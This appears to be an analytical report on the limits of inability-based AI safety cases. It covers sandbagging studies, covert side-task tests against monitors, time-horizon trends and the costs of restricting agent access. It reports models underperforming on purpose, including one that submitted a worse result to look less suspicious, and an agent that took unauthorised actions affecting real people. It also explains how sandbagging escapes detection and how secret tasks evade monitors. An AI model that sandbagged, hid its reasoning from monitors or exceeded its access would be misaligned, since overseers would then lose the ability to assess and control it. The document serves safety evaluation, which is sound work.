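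Tests also become less informative as models improve, because a test that a model nearly always passes can't show where its ability ends. Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates that timing two skilled people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including task design.

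When tests aren't hard enough, developers fall back on opinion. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model had passed most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic based this judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. A survey of 16 people who work for the developer is weak evidence for a safety case, though staff opinion may well be a better guide to a model's limits than a test. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of the unreleased Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

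### When a model holds back

In an early demonstration of sandbagging, van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping up their general performance, according to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). The models did this because researchers had instructed or trained them to, not because they chose to.

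Clumsy sandbagging can leave traces. In the 2026 experiment, researchers told a small model, Llama-3-8B, to underperform on multiple-choice questions. It mostly did so by favouring certain positions in the list, choosing E or F 58% of the time. A tester could notice that pattern without knowing how good the model was. A more skilful model would presumably spread its wrong answers across the options.

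In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried a harder version of the problem. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people, who didn't know which models were which, had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models.

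The investigators then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance on that test. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, presumably because the original testing hadn't brought out their full ability, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, which is worse than guessing.

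For an inability argument, though, restoring the performance matters more than explaining why it was low. If a model still fails after being trained on examples from the test, the developer has better evidence of inability without having to decide whether the model was dishonest. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now, but warn that performance may be easier to restore in a model that needs a password to perform well than in one that sandbags for its own reasons. The examples also have to come from the same test, since training on other tasks didn't work. If the testers can't do the task either, they may not have correct answers to train the model on.

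Where this training isn't possible, testers have to judge whether the model is underperforming on purpose, which is a question about motive. To judge this for GPT-5, METR used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning and asked OpenAI for assurances about how it had made the model, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, though it found many instances of cheating in the review.

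Another approach is to compare a model's scores with and without a reason to fail. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes giving a model data-analysis questions either plainly or with a warning that a high score would lead to the removal of some of its abilities. A lower score with the warning suggests sandbagging, even if nobody knows the model's true ability. But the instructions in this experiment also told the model to underperform covertly. A model with its own reasons to hide an ability might do so with or without the warning, and its scores would then match.

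An assessor can't use a low test score to estimate how likely a model is to lack a dangerous ability without also estimating how likely it is to deliberately hide it. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability, and her test would reveal it 90% of the time in a model that tries. If she is sure the model tried, a low score reduces the chance to about 9%. If she thinks a model with the ability has a 10% chance of sandbagging successfully, the same score reduces it only to 16%. If she puts the chance of sandbagging at 50%, it falls only to 35%.

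### What tests of covert skill have found

Covert abilities matter most in Anthropic's risk reports. By April 2026 the company could no longer say that Claude Mythos Preview lacked the ordinary skills to cause serious harm. It thought that with enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again, the model might be able to do everything required by the routes to harm the company had listed. Any claim of inability therefore had to be that the model couldn't do these things secretly and on the first attempt. The table gives the main results from Anthropic's update on the model.

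| Ability | Result | Anthropic's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque reasoning | The model did just as well at maths when a paraphrase replaced its written reasoning | It wasn't using a private code, and complicated reasoning probably has to appear in what it writes |
| Secret keeping | It completed a secret side task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time when it wrote out long reasoning, up from about 0% for earlier models | It may be better than Opus 4.6 at hiding things, but is still poor at it |
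| Careful and decisive action | Told to act only when confident, it attempted one secret task and succeeded about 35% of the time, but the same instruction lowered its success rate in another test | It can't reliably recognise a good opportunity |

At a success rate of 3.8%, a model would need about 26 attempts for each success, and overseers might notice some of the failures. This is reassuring if the model acts at random, but the 35% figure, which is about nine times as high, may be more relevant to a model that chooses when to act. Anthropic suspected that the 35% result was a coincidence or that the test made opportunities unusually easy to judge, and the other test's result gives some support to both explanations.

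The tests may make secrecy too hard, because the prompt contains the secret and the model might repeat it by accident. A model with a hidden goal of its own wouldn't have this difficulty. Training may also have helped the model hide its reasoning. A technical error gave the system that assigned rewards access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of one stage of training. Anthropic didn't know whether this had taught the model to control what it wrote in its reasoning.

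Sandbagging is particularly hard to rule out here. Training worked as a remedy for Taylor and colleagues, but training a model to get secret tasks past a monitor may teach it a skill it didn't have. Anthropic tried many prompts and a version of the model that was less inclined to refuse harmful requests, and neither improved the secrecy scores. It also argued, as it had about Opus 4, that the scores fitted the trend from earlier models.

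The trend was not entirely smooth, since Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview, the stronger model overall, at keeping a password secret and at taking an action at a specified low rate. In one test of research ability, Mythos Preview deliberately submitted a worse result than it could have, to look less suspicious. Anthropic remained moderately confident that sandbagging hadn't spoiled its results, partly because it saw no planning to sandbag in the transcripts. But the tests were meant to establish, among other things, whether the model can plan without showing it in the transcripts.

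Newer models seem to be better at controlling their visible reasoning and carrying out covert side tasks. In September, Anthropic ranked Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at both.

### How soon an inability argument expires

Developers replace their models quickly. Mythos 5.2 came out ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, and METR (2026) judged it a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, though still probably unable to automate AI research fully. A company that relies on its models being unable to act against their overseers therefore needs to know how long that will remain true as it adopts new ones.

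The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

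A year contains 12/3.6, or about 3.3, doublings, and 2^3.3 is about 10. An argument that needs certain tasks to stay out of reach for a year therefore has to survive a tenfold rise. If the trend continues, a task that takes a person *T* hours will come within reach after

3.6 × log₂(*T*/27) months.

| Time a skilled person needs | Months until a model succeeds half the time |
|---|---|
| 54 hours | 3.6 |
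| 108 hours | 7 |
| 270 hours (about seven working weeks) | 12 |
| 1,000 hours (about six months' work) | 19 |
| 2,000 hours (about a year's work) | 22 |

Even these dates are too generous for a safety case, because few overseers would accept a 50% chance that an agent could carry out a sabotage plan. Suppose the chance of success follows the curve used in the standard model of ability, with difficulty equal to the natural logarithm of the time a person needs. A model with a horizon of *h* hours then succeeds with probability

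*h* / (*h* + *T*).

For an AI's chance of completing a task to be only 1%, the task must be 99 times as long as the AI's horizon, so today it must take a person about 2,700 hours. For the chance to still be 1% in a year, the task must take about 27,000 hours, or 13 years of one person's work. The true curve may be steeper, which would make these figures smaller, but very few harmful acts would take anyone 13 years.

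The growth rate of AI time horizons seems better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error that size would move an expiry date by only about four months.

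Estimates for single models can be much less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that spans about 13 months of progress. In January Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was much too low. Her first guess now looks close to METR's figure of 27 hours, although METR has changed its tasks since then.

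Multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive, but the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to linear for longer tasks, which matter for today's models.

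A bigger doubt is whether the trend applies to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If harmful acts are as messy as ordinary office work, and the gap stays the same, an inability argument could hold for about a year and a half longer than the table suggests. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would give overseers even more time. But it may close once companies learn to organise work to suit the agents.

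### Why covert skill may follow a different path

Time horizons are only a rough guide to how soon a model could act secretly. Developers train models heavily on work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in progress mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that abilities that are harder to check might not have sped up as much. Nobody is knowingly rewarding models for keeping secrets from their overseers, so that skill may well grow more slowly.

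Deciding when to act also takes judgement, and models' judgement is still weak. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Consistent with this, Mythos Preview's covert skills had improved in only some tests, even though it was a much larger advance on Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been on their predecessors.

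A person can leak a document in a few minutes, so a model with a time horizon of 27 hours has had the basic skill for years, and only its inability to avoid notice would prevent it from leaking one. Covert skill could also improve abruptly. A model that reveals what it is doing in its written reasoning will fail at nearly every secret task, even if it has the other skills required. If it then learns to control its reasoning, it could start succeeding at many of these tasks at once. The rise from about 0% to 3.8% on secret tasks is too small to show whether this has begun, and there are too few published results to calculate a doubling time.

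A developer could set an expiry date for each inability argument and test covert skills directly before then. Three months would be a sensible limit at the current pace, since general ability nearly doubles in that time. The tests would also have to include the agent's newest tools.

### What restricting access costs

Even when an agent has the skill to cause harm, its overseers can deny it the opportunity, and some restrictions have few drawbacks. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately given it internet access for a task set in a simulated network, as they normally did at the time. According to Anthropic, they no longer do so by default.

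Restricting an agent's access reduces its usefulness much more when it needs that access for its job. In its April update, Anthropic said staff were using Mythos Preview widely for research, model training and security, sometimes without much human involvement. The model couldn't manage access permissions, which was a useful limit. But it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions Anthropic was worried about, and limited access alone wasn't enough for the company to rule out any of the routes to harm it had listed.

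People tend to give AI models more access as the models become more capable. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best aligned model so far but thought it probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment, partly because staff trusted it with more access. Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs.

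By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A rule that a person must read every line written by AI would now apply to most of the company's new production code. Suppose an engineer can properly review 20 changes a day and her agents produce 40. She can review half of them, but only a quarter if the agents' output doubles. The company then has to hire more reviewers, slow the agents down or accept more unread code. Most companies will be tempted to accept more unread code, because doing so adds no expense or delay until something goes wrong.

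The loss of research could be larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

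If the pace of progress has doubled, and AI accounts for between half and all of the increase, taking AI agents off research entirely would slow progress by 25% to 50%. Few companies would do that voluntarily while their competitors carried on. But a slowdown would make the AIs' inability last longer. If every leading developer slowed by that much, and growth in time horizons slowed in proportion, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to between 4.8 and 7.2 months, and a tenfold rise would take 16 to 24 months instead of 12.

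Most restrictions are far less drastic than a ban. An agent that tests ideas on an isolated copy of the code may lose very little without access to the live systems. An agent that repairs those systems overnight would be nearly useless without that access, and waking an engineer to approve each repair would remove much of the reason for using an agent.
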